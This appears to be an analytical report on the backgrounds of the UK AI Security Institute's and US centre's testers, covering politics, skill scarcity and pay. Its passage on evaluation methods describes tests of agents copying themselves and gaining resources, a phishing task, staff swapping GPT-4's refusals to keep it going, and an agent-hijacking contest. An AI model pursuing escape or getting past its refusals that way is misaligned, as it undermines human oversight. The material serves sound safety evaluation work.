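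| Adam Beaumont | Interim director until 2026 | Chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | No |
| Nate Burnikell | Deputy director, now chief strategy officer | Career civil servant | No |
| Henry de Zoete | Director since August 2026 | Start-up founder and prime minister's AI adviser | No |
| Pawan Mudigonda | Research director | Google DeepMind research scientist | No |

Leung is hard to classify because her team at OpenAI worked on regulation and international governance, which is policy work, but also on safety protocols for future models. The middle tier contains 3 of the 12 (25%) if she is included and 2 (17%) if she is not.

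The split between managers and research leaders is sharper. Hogarth, Ilott, Beaumont, Burnikell and de Zoete ran the organisation, and none of them came from the safety community. Two or three of the seven research leaders did, or 29% to 43%. Ilott had led the Cabinet Office's COVID strategy team. Beaumont, according to the UK government's *Interim Director* page, had overseen an AI research lab and helped to lead the response to terrorist attacks. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) credits de Zoete with a key part in setting up the institute. Although the UK government's *Nate Burnikell* page lists Burnikell as the taskforce's "Head of Safety", he had come up through the civil service and had worked on housing Ukrainian refugees.

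The share from safety organisations has fallen among the institute's leaders. In February 2024 the three research directors were Gal, Irving and Summerfield. The AI Security Institute now lists two, Summerfield and Mudigonda, and neither came from a safety team. Irving, who is leaving, had led work on aligning advanced AI at Google DeepMind. Mudigonda also came from Google DeepMind, but he helped to build AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to invent better algorithms. Leung is no longer listed as chief technology officer, and the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) gives September 2026 as the date of her move to vice-chair.

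Early research leaders may have mattered most because they attracted other recruits. Hogarth recalled that a potential recruit in July 2023 doubted the taskforce would ever get someone like Irving. After Irving joined, Hogarth pitched recruits on the chance to work with Summerfield, Irving, Leung and Gal. Two of those four were Oxford professors, so the appeal did not come only from the safety community.

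### The conflict-of-interest criticism

Shortly before the first AI safety summit, held in November 2023, the journalistic nonprofit The Citizens published an investigation attacking the taskforce's membership. It called the group "riddled with conflicts of interest" and objected to members' ties to large technology companies and to effective altruism. Byline Times published a version of the investigation as *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

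The Citizens examined four people. Matt Clifford, vice-chair of the advisory board, had co-founded an investment company that took money from two founders of DeepMind. Google had given millions of dollars to the Montreal institute of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Both complaints are about industry, and neither man was recruited from an alignment organisation. The other two cases involve the safety community. Paul Christiano had worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and co-founded the Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals. The Citizens reported that Krueger had received five grants from funders linked to effective altruism. The grants add up to $2.34 million, and Byline Times wrote that he had received about that much "personally". This could easily mislead, since grants of this size to an academic usually pay for a research group.

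The Citizens' evidence about who tested the models is thin, because it did not look at the engineers and researchers who ran the tests. Clifford, Bengio and Christiano sat on an advisory board, alongside the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser. Krueger helped to plan the research for about six months and then went back to academia. The Citizens' best point is about procurement. Christiano advised the taskforce while it was working with an organisation he had co-founded, and that deserved a public explanation whatever anyone thinks of effective altruism.

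The official answer was that all appointments would follow the department's usual conflict-of-interest policy and business appointment rules. The business appointment rules cover jobs that people take after they leave government, so they would not have covered a grant that Krueger received before he arrived. The data DSIT publishes under those rules is about former senior officials and special advisers. The conflict-of-interest policy could have been relevant, but the department did not reply when The Citizens asked how it worked in practice, or whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The clearest public example of the rules being applied is Hogarth's sale of his Anthropic stake.

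The Citizens asked why the government had not picked experts "with a different outlook". Even strict enforcement of rules about money and jobs would not have addressed this, because a researcher who believes that AI could be catastrophic has nothing to declare if they own no shares and hold no grants.

### A range for each tier

The calculation for early 2024 starts from the September 2023 list. If the institute's only hires from the safety community were two people straight from alignment nonprofits and one from the Berkeley centre, that community's share of the 23 researchers in February was 9% by the narrow definition and 13% by the middle one. If later hiring kept the September proportions, the shares were 29% and 43%.

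The 2026 estimate assumes that half of the roughly 100 technical staff work on subjects close to the safety community's own, such as safeguards, alignment, control and autonomy. The other half work on cyber misuse, chemistry and biology, effects on society, and software. Based on the red team, a reasonable guess for the first half is 5–25% in the narrow tier, 15–45% in the middle and 50–80% in the broad. There is almost no evidence for the second half, and the guesses are 1–5%, 5–15% and 10–30%. The 2026 column below averages the two halves. The early broad figure adds the same 20 to 25 points for pipeline-only recruits as the 2026 figure.

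| Tier | February 2024, 23 researchers | 2026, about 100 technical staff | Confidence in the 2026 range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10–30% | 3–15% | Moderate, about 75% |
| Middle | 15–45% | 10–30% | Fairly low, about 65% |
| Broad | 35–70% | 30–55% | Low, about 50% |

The last column gives the rough probability that the true share falls within each range. The narrow tier has the highest probability because alignment nonprofits are small and could not have supplied dozens of testers without losing nearly all their staff. The broad tier's probability is only slightly above 50%, because it depends on old courses and grants that people may never mention. All the 2024 ranges are less certain than the 2026 ones because they are based on a single sentence in a progress report.

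The share in the narrow tier has probably fallen, and the share in the middle tier may well have fallen too, but the number of people has probably risen. In the middle tier, the estimate rises from 3–10 people (15–45% of 23) to 10–30 people (10–30% of 100).

An easy way to check the middle tier would be to look up the last employers of the 15 people on the Commission's 2025 list. If the true share were 30%, eight or more of the 15 would fall in that tier only about one time in 20, so a result that high would mean the range is probably too low. Finding none would be weaker evidence, because it would happen about one time in five if the true share were 10%.

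## How many of the US centre's testers came from safety organisations

The US centre has published fewer names than the UK institute, and it has changed directors several times since early 2025. Its founding leaders are easy to classify, but only a handful of its technical staff are, so the estimate for technical staff relies heavily on the UK estimate.

### The seven leaders of April 2024

The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, chose a director and a chief technology officer in February 2024 and added five more leaders in April. Only one of the seven, Paul Christiano, came from an alignment organisation.

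| Leader | Role | Background | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director | White House economic policy adviser | None |
| Elham Tabassi | Chief technology officer | Long-serving NIST scientist | None |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety | Founder of the Alignment Research Center; earlier led OpenAI's language model alignment team | Narrow |
| Adam Russell | Chief vision officer | Head of a University of Southern California AI division; earlier a manager at defence and intelligence research agencies | None |
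| Mara Quintero Campbell | Acting chief operating officer and chief of staff | Manager in another part of the Commerce Department | None |
| Rob Reich | Senior adviser | Stanford political science professor | None |
| Mark Latonero | Head of international engagement | White House AI policy official; earlier a NIST adviser | None |

Christiano also counts under the middle and broad rules, so the community's known share of the leaders was 1 in 7 (14%) under all three.

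The headcount understates Christiano's importance to the testing. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* lists him as the only one of the five April appointees whose job was to design and conduct tests of frontier models, mainly for abilities that matter for national security. Russell worked on strategy, Campbell on operations, Reich on relations with civil society and Latonero on foreign partners. Tabassi, as chief technology officer, presumably had some authority over the tests too. If only Christiano and Tabassi are counted, as the leaders with a direct hand in testing, one of the two came from the safety community.

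Christiano had also launched the project that became METR, which tested GPT-4 in 2023. It was one of the very few groups that had run such tests before the US government hired him to run its own.

### The staff below them

The centre's size is uncertain. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, published in summer 2026, put the UK institute's staff at more than three times the centre's. The centre therefore had fewer than about 83 people (250 ÷ 3) if the comparison covers all staff, or fewer than about 35 technical staff if it covers only those.

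The budget makes the lower end of the range more likely. Transformer put the centre's funding for the year at about $15 million, made up of the usual $10 million and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. At an assumed $250,000 per person for pay and overheads, $15 million would cover 60 people and leave nothing for computing. Thirty technical staff is a reasonable working figure, but 20 or 45 would not be surprising.

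Very few of the centre's testers have a public record that anyone could classify. Two of them, Benjamin Edelman and Maia Hamin, wrote *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, for which the centre's staff built a tool to search old test transcripts for cheating. Edelman leads the centre's work on the security of AI agents. He has a Harvard doctorate in computer science, according to TechCongress' *Ben Edelman*, and nothing in that profile suggests he has worked at an alignment nonprofit or on a company's safety team. He belongs in the broad tier only if the TechCongress fellowship, which places technologists in government, counts as part of the pipeline. Hamin is classed as unknown in all three tiers.

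A third tester, Ryan Steed, shows why fellows need a separate list. In *Ryan Steed*, he describes himself as a research scientist at the centre, supported by an AI policy fellowship from Princeton University. He joined in 2025 after a doctorate in machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon. His ties to Princeton and Carnegie Mellon don't put him in the narrow or middle tier, and counting him in the broad tier would require evidence of some other fellowship, course or grant.

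Steed also co-wrote the report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) with five others. NIST's *New Report* explains that the centre produced it jointly with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, so some of the five probably work for the laboratory, and it would be a mistake to count them all as centre staff without checking.

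People the centre does not employ also do much of the work. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest that Gray Swan, a security company, ran for the public. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 frontier models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. The centre helped to design the analysis. It also leads a taskforce of experts from other agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. With help like this, a small staff can complete many evaluations, and the centre had finished more than 40 by May 2026, the Miami Herald reported.

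The examples of Edelman and Steed weakly suggest that the centre hired a good number of its researchers from ordinary doctoral programmes, but published authors may not be typical of the staff. Transformer reported that the centre is widely believed to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but named only Christiano as an example. Transformer's praise for a prominent member of the safety community deserves slightly less weight because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the talent pipeline.

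### The threat to resign over Christiano

In March 2024, a month before Raimondo announced Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it, citing at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the situation. Employees reportedly feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism and to longtermism, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future, could compromise the institute's objectivity. One source alleged that officials had rushed him through the hiring process and that nobody had known until that day. The choice reportedly came directly from Raimondo.

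The complaint about process followed an earlier one. In December 2023, members of the House Science Committee from both parties criticised NIST for a lack of transparency about research grants connected with the new institute. NIST had not announced a competition for the money, some of which might have gone to RAND. A scientist with no opinion about longtermism could reasonably have objected to a second decision made in the same way.

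Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, partly defended Christiano's appointment to VentureBeat. President Biden's executive order required NIST to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" for that work. This seems too generous, because Christiano's expertise was in machine learning and testing models, and he would have needed to work with chemists and biologists. Kaushik also sympathised with the scientists, and hoped that Raimondo would reconsider if NIST was going to lose its best people over the appointment.

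Sceptical readers noticed that VentureBeat's story did not establish how many people had threatened to leave, which could have been as few as two, or say whether its sources worked at NIST. A frightened employee might well have asked the reporter to leave that out. Some NIST staff were probably angry enough to talk about leaving, but there is little evidence of a wider revolt.

No NIST scientist is publicly known to have resigned over the appointment. Christiano stayed through the change of president. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation still described him as a senior technical adviser at the centre.

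### Departures in 2025

Kelly left in February 2025, within weeks of Donald Trump's return to office. As director, she had overseen the agreements that let the institute test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She had come from Biden's White House, and new presidents commonly replace people from the previous administration.

Less is known about the testers. Political Wire's *Trump Pushes Out AI Experts Hired by Biden* (2025) describes the removal of AI specialists across the federal government who had worked on projects such as shortening Social Security waits and simplifying tax filing. Most lost their jobs quickly, and agencies then looked for people with the same experience. Few if any of these specialists tested frontier models, so their dismissals don't count as losses from the centre. But they show that a technical expert with no connection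 to the safety community could lose a federal job in 2025. The centre's own staff were vulnerable for another reason, because almost all were recent hires, who have weaker protection against dismissal. ABC News reported that staff had left the centre but didn't say how many.

### The directors of 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the centre, but he lasted only four days. Transformer reported that the White House had stepped in to remove him. The department said it had picked someone else while Burns was still going through onboarding, according to Mitchell (2026) in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. Both accounts could be true, since onboarding would still be under way on a new director's fourth day.

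His replacement, Chris Fall, had a conventional government science career and belongs in no tier. He had directed the Department of Energy's Office of Science and served as acting chief scientist at the Office of Naval Research, according to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*.

He was in charge when administration officials told the centre in June to pause public reports on the models it reviewed while they put a new executive order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The order gave the National Security Agency and two other bodies a classified testing role, and some officials thought this duplicated the centre's work. Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing where possible (*CAISI Letter*,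 2026), so the centre's work had some support outside the party that had founded it.

Despite the halt, in July the centre and the UK institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. The senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party cited this assessment in a letter (Khanna, 2026) and complained that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing what it learned about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

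Fall resigned the same month. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said that his appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head and still held the post in November. Raman is a former dean of engineering at Purdue University whose research covered atomic force microscopy, human biomechanics and electronics manufacturing, according to ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026). He too belongs in no tier.

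Meanwhile, control was moving towards the White House. Reuters, citing The Information, reported in October that about six months earlier, around the time of the Burns episode, the commerce secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. The three senior officials the administration planned to move to the White House would report to those two men. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that White House officials had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of their offices. Some critics fear this could lead the government to soften or bury findings that embarrass the industry. Others think a centre closer to the president might get more attention and money.

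### Anthropic ties and safety beliefs

People objected to Christiano in 2024 because of what they thought he believed, but the reported objection to Burns was that he had worked at Anthropic. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and the defence secretary had declared it a supply-chain risk. Transformer attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, and Khanna wrote that many people believed the same. Neither mentions an objection to Burns's views on AI risk.

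Burns's case shows why the two objections are easy to confuse. He had done alignment research at OpenAI, and he belongs in the middle tier if his last team at Anthropic worked on safety. A rule against former Anthropic staff would exclude many people who worry about catastrophic AI, because the company employs so many of them. But it would also exclude a former Anthropic sales manager, and would not exclude a METR researcher who shared Burns's fears.

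Christiano had written about the dangers of misaligned AI for years before Trump took office, and he kept a post at the centre. This is some evidence that safety beliefs alone did not disqualify anyone. In September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*).

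The comparison is imperfect because Christiano was a technical adviser by then and Burns was to be the director, a far more visible post. Christiano also had his own tie to Anthropic, since he was a trustee of the trust that elects some of the company's directors until he joined the government in 2024. The administration may have applied a stricter standard to a director than to an adviser. Officials could also have disliked Burns's opinions without saying so. With those reservations, company politics better explains what happened to Burns.

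### The risk of relying on one recruiting pool

A recruiting pool is politically risky if its members share something that a government might turn against. Members of the safety community often share an employer, a funder or a set of beliefs. Suppose that 9 testers on a team of 30 came from the community, and that 3 of the 9 had worked for Anthropic. The team would lose 3 people if the government purged former Anthropic staff, but it could lose all 9 if the government purged everyone who had ever held a grant from one large donor. Those 9 would probably include the people who knew most about elicitation.

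Nothing on that scale is known to have happened at the centre. The larger loss may be people who never applied. Burns's four days in the job were a warning to anyone at Anthropic thinking of moving to Washington, and Anthropic is one of the biggest employers of the people the centre needs.

Fellows who test models on outside funding could also face criticism over who pays them. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* examined how the Biden White House borrowed an AI expert from Georgetown University, which kept paying his salary while the government reimbursed it every month. Such arrangements are legal and fairly ordinary, but this one still drew a critical investigation.

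The pool is also small enough that companies and governments compete for the same people. When Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, he agreed to recuse himself from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. The centre could still list its best-known tester as an adviser, but he could no longer test models for it. Two months later, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, introduced him as head of the Alignment Research Center and described his government post as a former one.

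Hiring from outside the safety community did not protect the centre, however. Kelly, who came from the White House, left soon after the change of president, and Fall, who came from government science, stayed for three months. The June instruction to stop publishing came from worries about misuse of the models and a struggle over which officials should review them. No public account gives the testers' backgrounds as a reason, so a centre with nobody from the safety community would probably have received the same instruction.

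A wider mix of recruits would therefore have made it less likely that a quarrel with a single company or donor would empty the team, but it would have done little to stop officials from ignoring the centre, which was the larger problem. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, and the centre seems to have tested one of them only days before Anthropic took it offline. Transformer concluded that the centre's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

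### A range for each tier

Because so few names are known, the best available method is to adapt the estimate for the UK institute. In that estimate, half of the British technical staff worked on subjects close to the safety community's own. The US centre's remit is narrower, so a quarter is a more reasonable assumption. The British rates for the narrow tier then give a low end of 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2% and a high end of 0.25 × 25% + 0.75 × 5% = 10%.

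The same calculation gives about 8–23% for the middle tier and 20–43% for the broad one. These ranges are too narrow because they are based on British rates that were partly guesses, and the US team had a different hiring system and much less funding, so the table uses wider ranges.

| Tier | Calculated from British rates | Estimate for mid-2026 | People in a team of 30 | Confidence in the estimate |
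|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 2–10% | 2–15% | 1–4 | Moderate, about 70% |
| Middle | 8–23% | 5–30% | 2–9 | Fairly low, about 60% |
| Broad | 20–43% | 15–50% | 5–15 | Low, about 50% |

The estimate is for the months before Christiano's recusal. One person is about 3% of a team of 30, so if Christiano was the only tester in the narrow tier, his departure alone could take the narrow share from 3% to zero. In that case, the community's direct contribution to American testing depended for two years on one man, who held the most important post.

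## How scarce the skills for testing frontier models were

A government can replace a tester like Christiano only if someone else can do the work and will accept a government salary. People who call evaluators scarce often don't distinguish between these two conditions. In 2023, only a few parts of the work needed rare skills. The shortage of people willing to take the pay cut was probably worse than the shortage of people who could learn the job.

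### The seven jobs in one evaluation

One of the earliest dangerous capability evaluations shows how many kinds of work go into a test. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at ARC Evals examined whether AI agents could get money and computing power, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions. The team built four agents from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave each 12 tasks, but the agents completed only the easiest ones.

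Beth Barnes, METR's founder, explained in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024) that evaluators begin with a scenario in which something very bad happens, then list what the model would have to do at each step. For example, a model copying itself against a government's wishes would need computers, so it might have to find criminal groups willing to rent it servers. Security testers already had detailed scenarios for network intrusions, and biologists had them for pathogens, but safety researchers had done most of the detailed thinking about models that escape human control.

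Evaluators then turn the story into repeatable tasks. In the hardest ARC Evals task, the agent had to get a real student's Harvard password by sending a deceptive email. The student had agreed to take part, and staff intercepted the emails and played the student's role. For each task the team wrote instructions for the agent, for setting up its computer, for simulating the outside world and for scoring the result. Small errors can ruin a task. Barnes gave the example of one that works on a researcher's laptop but is impossible in a data centre, because a website flags the connection as a bot. A team that missed this would wrongly attribute the failure to the model.

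The agent also needs software that sends the goal to the model, carries out the action the model proposes on a virtual computer, reports the outcome back, and repeats. Similar programs were already circulating in 2023, and Kinniment and colleagues did not present theirs as a major technical contribution. A good software engineer from almost any industry could have built it.

Elicitation was harder. During the phishing run, GPT-4 refused ten times, on about 6% of its actions. Staff replaced its refusals with a sentence in which it agreed to make a plan, which usually got it to continue. Other failures were harder to interpret. The agent passed its research to a new copy of the model without mentioning the target's link to Harvard, and the copy looked up a different person with the same name. A tester has to judge whether a mistake like that is a real limit of the model or would disappear with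 a better prompt. In 2023, company engineers had the most practice at this because they had trained the models, and some safety researchers had practice from early access.

A human baseline shows how well people do on a task given to a model. For the UK institute's simulated network attack, the baseline is the 20 hours a skilled hacker would need. METR once asked a research engineer from Anthropic to attempt one of its tasks. The engineer spent the whole time on an ambitious approach that failed, and scored zero. One expert's score can therefore be badly misleading, and hiring several is expensive. Designing the comparison is familiar work for psychologists, measurement scientists and anyone who has written a work test for job applicants.

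The statistics were also familiar, and any trained statistician could have explained the limits of ARC Evals' 48 runs, one for each agent on each task. If an agent would succeed in 30% of attempts, a single run has a 70% chance of missing the ability, while ten independent runs would miss it only about 3% of the time (0.7 to the power of ten). Repeating the same runs would have added little because the team had set the models to give their most predictable answers, so they would have needed variants of each task.

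Finally, somebody has to tell officials what the result means, which takes more than clear writing. Apollo Research admitted in *The Evals Gap* (2024) that its evaluators had struggled to draw robust conclusions from their own tests of OpenAI's o1-preview, or to link them to concrete recommendations.

| Job | Who had the skill in 2023 | How scarce it was |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the threat | Security testers for cyberattacks, biologists for pathogens, safety researchers for loss of control | Scarce for loss of control |
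| Write tasks | Subject experts, working with someone who knew how models fail | Fairly scarce |
| Build the agent software | Software engineers in most industries | Common |
| Elicit the best performance | Company engineers, some safety researchers, a few security testers | Scarce |
| Obtain a human baseline | Psychologists and measurement scientists, with subject experts to attempt the tasks | Common, but the experts were expensive |
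| Analyse the statistics | Statisticians and measurement scientists | Common |
| Report to officials | Civil servants, with help from a tester | Common, except for knowledge of AI |

The ratings in the last column are rough judgments. By these ratings, the safety community was a leading source of expertise in loss-of-control threats, task writing and elicitation. Company engineers could have handled task writing and elicitation if they had wanted the job.

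### How few people had done it before

Nobody seems to have published a count of the people who had evaluation experience in 2023. The ARC Evals paper has 13 authors. Early on, METR described the project as a small team of employees and contractors that had not yet completed an evaluation the team considered authoritative.

In 2023, the AI safety community had very roughly 40 to 75 experienced evaluators, assuming that between a tenth and a fifth of its technical researchers were testing models. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical AI safety research at about 300 full-time staff in 2022 and 600 in 2025, which implies about 380 in 2023 if growth was steady. The assumed share of a tenth to a fifth is a guess, and the estimate leaves out company engineers who tested models without calling it safety work. The total today is probably several hundred.

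Those early evaluators had what Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals* calls a "feeling for the model", a sense of how it will react to different prompts and which tricks will get more out of it. According to the guide, they often found this knowledge hard to put into words or pass on to less experienced colleagues. A government therefore could not have acquired it by hiring someone clever and giving them written instructions.

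Even METR, one of the most experienced testing groups in the world, was short of people, so a new government team could expect trouble too. Barnes told Filan in July 2024 that a lack of machine learning researchers was holding back METR's new tests, because only people who did such research knew what the tasks should be. METR had advertised for machine learning engineers that May, and in December 2023 it had offered outsiders a bounty for difficult new tasks.

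The work is also slow and often dull. Apollo Research estimated that one good set of tests can take a small team several months, and that running the tests is often only about 10% of the effort. Much of the rest is checking. SWE-bench, a popular test made of 2,294 real programming problems, contained many that were underspecified or impossible, and producing a reliable version meant hiring skilled engineers to check problems by hand. This part of the shortage has little to do with ability. Barnes said that most people don't want to do this kind of work, and that academics get a reasonable share of the credit for a dataset even if they skip this work.

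The best-known evidence for scarcity comes from the UK institute. Hogarth called its recruits "some of the hardest people to hire in the world" in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report. In its second, the Taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join. Hogarth attributed this to high pay in industry and the prestige of the leading companies, so his complaint was mostly that these researchers already worked elsewhere. He also had some incentive to stress how rare they were, because as chair he was trying to recruit them and justify unusual salaries.

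### How quickly newcomers learned

Apollo's guide also contains evidence against scarcity. It said that evaluation needed less background knowledge than many other fields, and that newcomers could make useful contributions very early. It advised readers to pick something interesting, measure it and improve the measurement, with a mentor if possible. It also noted that language models had made software engineering easier to learn. Apollo presumably wanted to attract people to a young field, so these claims may be slightly too optimistic.

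Job adverts partly support the claim that these skills were scarce. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* describes two posts that the taskforce advertised in October 2023. The research engineer needed excellent knowledge of training, prompting or evaluating current models, which few people had. The software engineer needed substantial experience of building secure, scalable systems, which an engineer at a bank might have had. Apollo Research likewise sought ordinary experience with cloud computing and Python in its advert *Evals Software Engineer (Infrastructure focus)*. Software posts like these make up a good part of any testing team.

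Little evidence shows how long the rarer skills took to learn. METR reported in its December 2023 post *METR is hiring* that many of its research assistants from earlier that year had become full-time researchers. They had worked beside some of the most experienced evaluators, so their progress is closer to a best case than an average. A government team with no experienced members would have learned more slowly.

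Eleven months after Hogarth arrived, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that its agents were among the top three on GAIA, a public benchmark of tasks for AI assistants. This is decent evidence that a new team could become good at elicitation within a year. By then, however, the team had more than 30 technical researchers and leaders who had run research groups at OpenAI and DeepMind. A team can also work day after day to improve its GAIA score, whereas nobody knows the highest score a model could get on a test of a dangerous ability.

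Xander Davies was running the institute's red team at 25, so years at a leading AI company were not essential. But Davies and his fellow team leader Alan Cooney had both practised in the safety community before the government hired them. Courses such as ARENA could teach prompting, agent software and testing tools in weeks. It is much less clear whether they could teach people to judge when a model has really reached its limit.

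One early result suggests that expert elicitation may have mattered less than its reputation implies. After testing GPT-4 before its release, ARC Evals forecast how quickly members of the public would find abilities that the testers had missed. Barnes said that what the public found was at the low end of those forecasts. The testers may have done an excellent job, or there may have been little more to find in GPT-4, in which case a moderately skilled team would have reached much the same answer. Barnes did not rule out that some untried technique could make GPT-4 far more capable.

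A capable machine learning engineer could probably have become a useful evaluator in three to nine months with an experienced colleague nearby, and in perhaps a year without one. The shortage in 2023 was therefore of the first few experienced people in each team, who could help everyone else learn faster.

### How Inspect made testing easier

Before 2024, most serious testing groups wrote their own software. In May 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, a free toolkit that does much of the same work. According to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025), JJ Allaire built Inspect during a sabbatical at the institute, having earlier founded RStudio, a company whose programs many statisticians use.

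An Inspect test has three parts. The dataset contains the questions or goals and the correct answers. The solver is the procedure the model follows to produce its answer, which can be one reply or a long series of actions with tools. The scorer compares the result with the correct answer. To repeat ARC Evals' simplest task, finding a password in a computer's files, a tester would put the goal and the password in the dataset, choose a ready-made solver that lets the model type commands on a sealed-off computer, and use a scorer that checks for a match. Inspect records every step, restarts runs that crash and can send the same test to models from different companies.

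Inspect removed a lot of the engineering work from testing. AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo abandoned its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect, because Inspect had features that would have taken Apollo months to build. METR built its testing platform on Inspect, and government bodies other than the institute also use Inspect. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* introduced a companion collection of dozens of ready-made tests, which now has more than 200. More than 240 people have contributed to the toolkit, though some may have only fixed a bug.

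Allaire (2024) wrote in *Case Study* that making Inspect open source had significantly lowered the barriers to entry. He was describing his own product, but Apollo's decision to switch to it is good independent support. A new team can run a standard test in an afternoon, and can add a line or two of code to try simple elicitation methods, such as having a model criticise and redo its answer.

Inspect helps much less with the rarer skills. A newcomer who runs all 200 tests still has to decide whether they cover the threat that worries ministers, and how far to trust a low score. Published tests can also leak into a model's training data, so a government needs some private ones. METR wrote down part of its know-how in its *Autonomy Evals Guide*, which has tasks, tools and advice on measuring a model's full ability. METR labelled the guide an early draft and warned readers to expect many mistakes.

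Large-scale testing also needs infrastructure that Inspect alone does not supply, including safe places to run untrusted code, records of every call to a company's model, and computers powerful enough to host open models. The institute found that each serious testing team had been building this from scratch, so it now publishes its own designs for other teams to use.

Inspect makes it harder to estimate how much the testing owed to the safety community. The man who built it did most to lower the skill needed for testing, but he made his career in statistical software, and nothing in his published biography suggests that he came from an alignment organisation. However, he built Inspect inside an institute that safety researchers helped to create and lead. A replacement team starting in mid-2023 would have had to work without Inspect for almost a year, while a team starting in 2025 could have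 downloaded it on its first day.

### What testers gave up in pay

The UK institute has always paid far more than most of the civil service and far less than the leading AI companies.

| Post | Date | Annual pay |
|---|---|---|
| Average civil servant in London | Late 2023 | About £39,000 |
| UK institute's first adverts | Late 2023 | £85,000–£135,000 |
| UK institute, most current offers | 2026 | £65,000–£145,000 |
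| Some OpenAI engineers in London | May 2026 | Nearly £450,000, plus shares |
| Highest-paid Anthropic research engineers in London | May 2026 | Up to £630,000, before shares |

The 2023 figures are from The Stack, and the company salaries are from City AM's *London AI jobs boom as Anthropic salaries hit £630k*. The current government range is from the AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest- Red Team*, which also shows how the institute pays more than normal pay scales allow. Its top band combines a £74,605 base salary with a £70,395 "technical allowance", so nearly half of the pay is a supplement for scarce skills. The employer also contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension, or about £21,600, which brings the total to roughly £167,000. Anthropic's highest advertised salary is almost four times that total, excluding shares.

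That comparison exaggerates how much pay many staff gave up. City AM reported that some of the best-paid jobs were for people who build and train large models, and estimated that only a few hundred people worldwide could do this at scale. A new PhD or a civil service programmer could not normally get one of these jobs. For a university postdoc, an institute salary of £105,000 would probably be a large pay rise. The pay gap mattered most for people who had already worked at a leading company, who were also the most likely to be good at elicitation.

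### Skill and the willingness to take the job

The safety community's share of the people with the right skills can differ from its share of those who would also work for the government, as an invented example shows. Suppose 300 people could do a senior evaluator's job, of whom 200 are ordinary company engineers and 100 are safety researchers. If 5% of the engineers and 30% of the safety researchers would accept a government salary, the government has 10 engineers and 30 safety researchers to choose from. The safety community then supplies three-quarters of the candidates, although it has only a third of the skilled people.

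The public accounts of people who took the pay cut fit this picture. Perrigo reported in a TIME profile that Jade Leung took a big cut when she left OpenAI. She said that a public body outside the companies developing AI should make decisions about it, a view shared by plenty of people with no fear of catastrophe. Geoffrey Irving's reasons were closer to the safety community's own. He wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that he worried safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. He had also felt uneasy at companies where his safety work might speed up AI, which would not have been a reason to leave for an engineer who thought faster progress was harmless.

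Irving also asked many people for advice, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. In most professions, friends would probably have told him to keep the higher salary. The safety community therefore gave its members moral and social support for taking a pay cut. Irving thought that senior technical researchers willing to work close to policy were in especially short supply. He had met many capable researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, which again suggests that willingness was scarcer than ability.

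Two leaders are a small and unusual sample, and people who join for ordinary career reasons rarely write essays about it. The institute also offered early access to unreleased models and freedom to publish. Some staff told The New York Times that they saw the job as a government "tour of duty". Yarin Gal kept his Oxford post while he was research director, so he gave up less than someone who resigned from a company. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, argued in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that its mission could still attract strong experts despite the limits on pay. He now works at a nonprofit focused on AI safety, so he may be most familiar with experts who are drawn to that mission.

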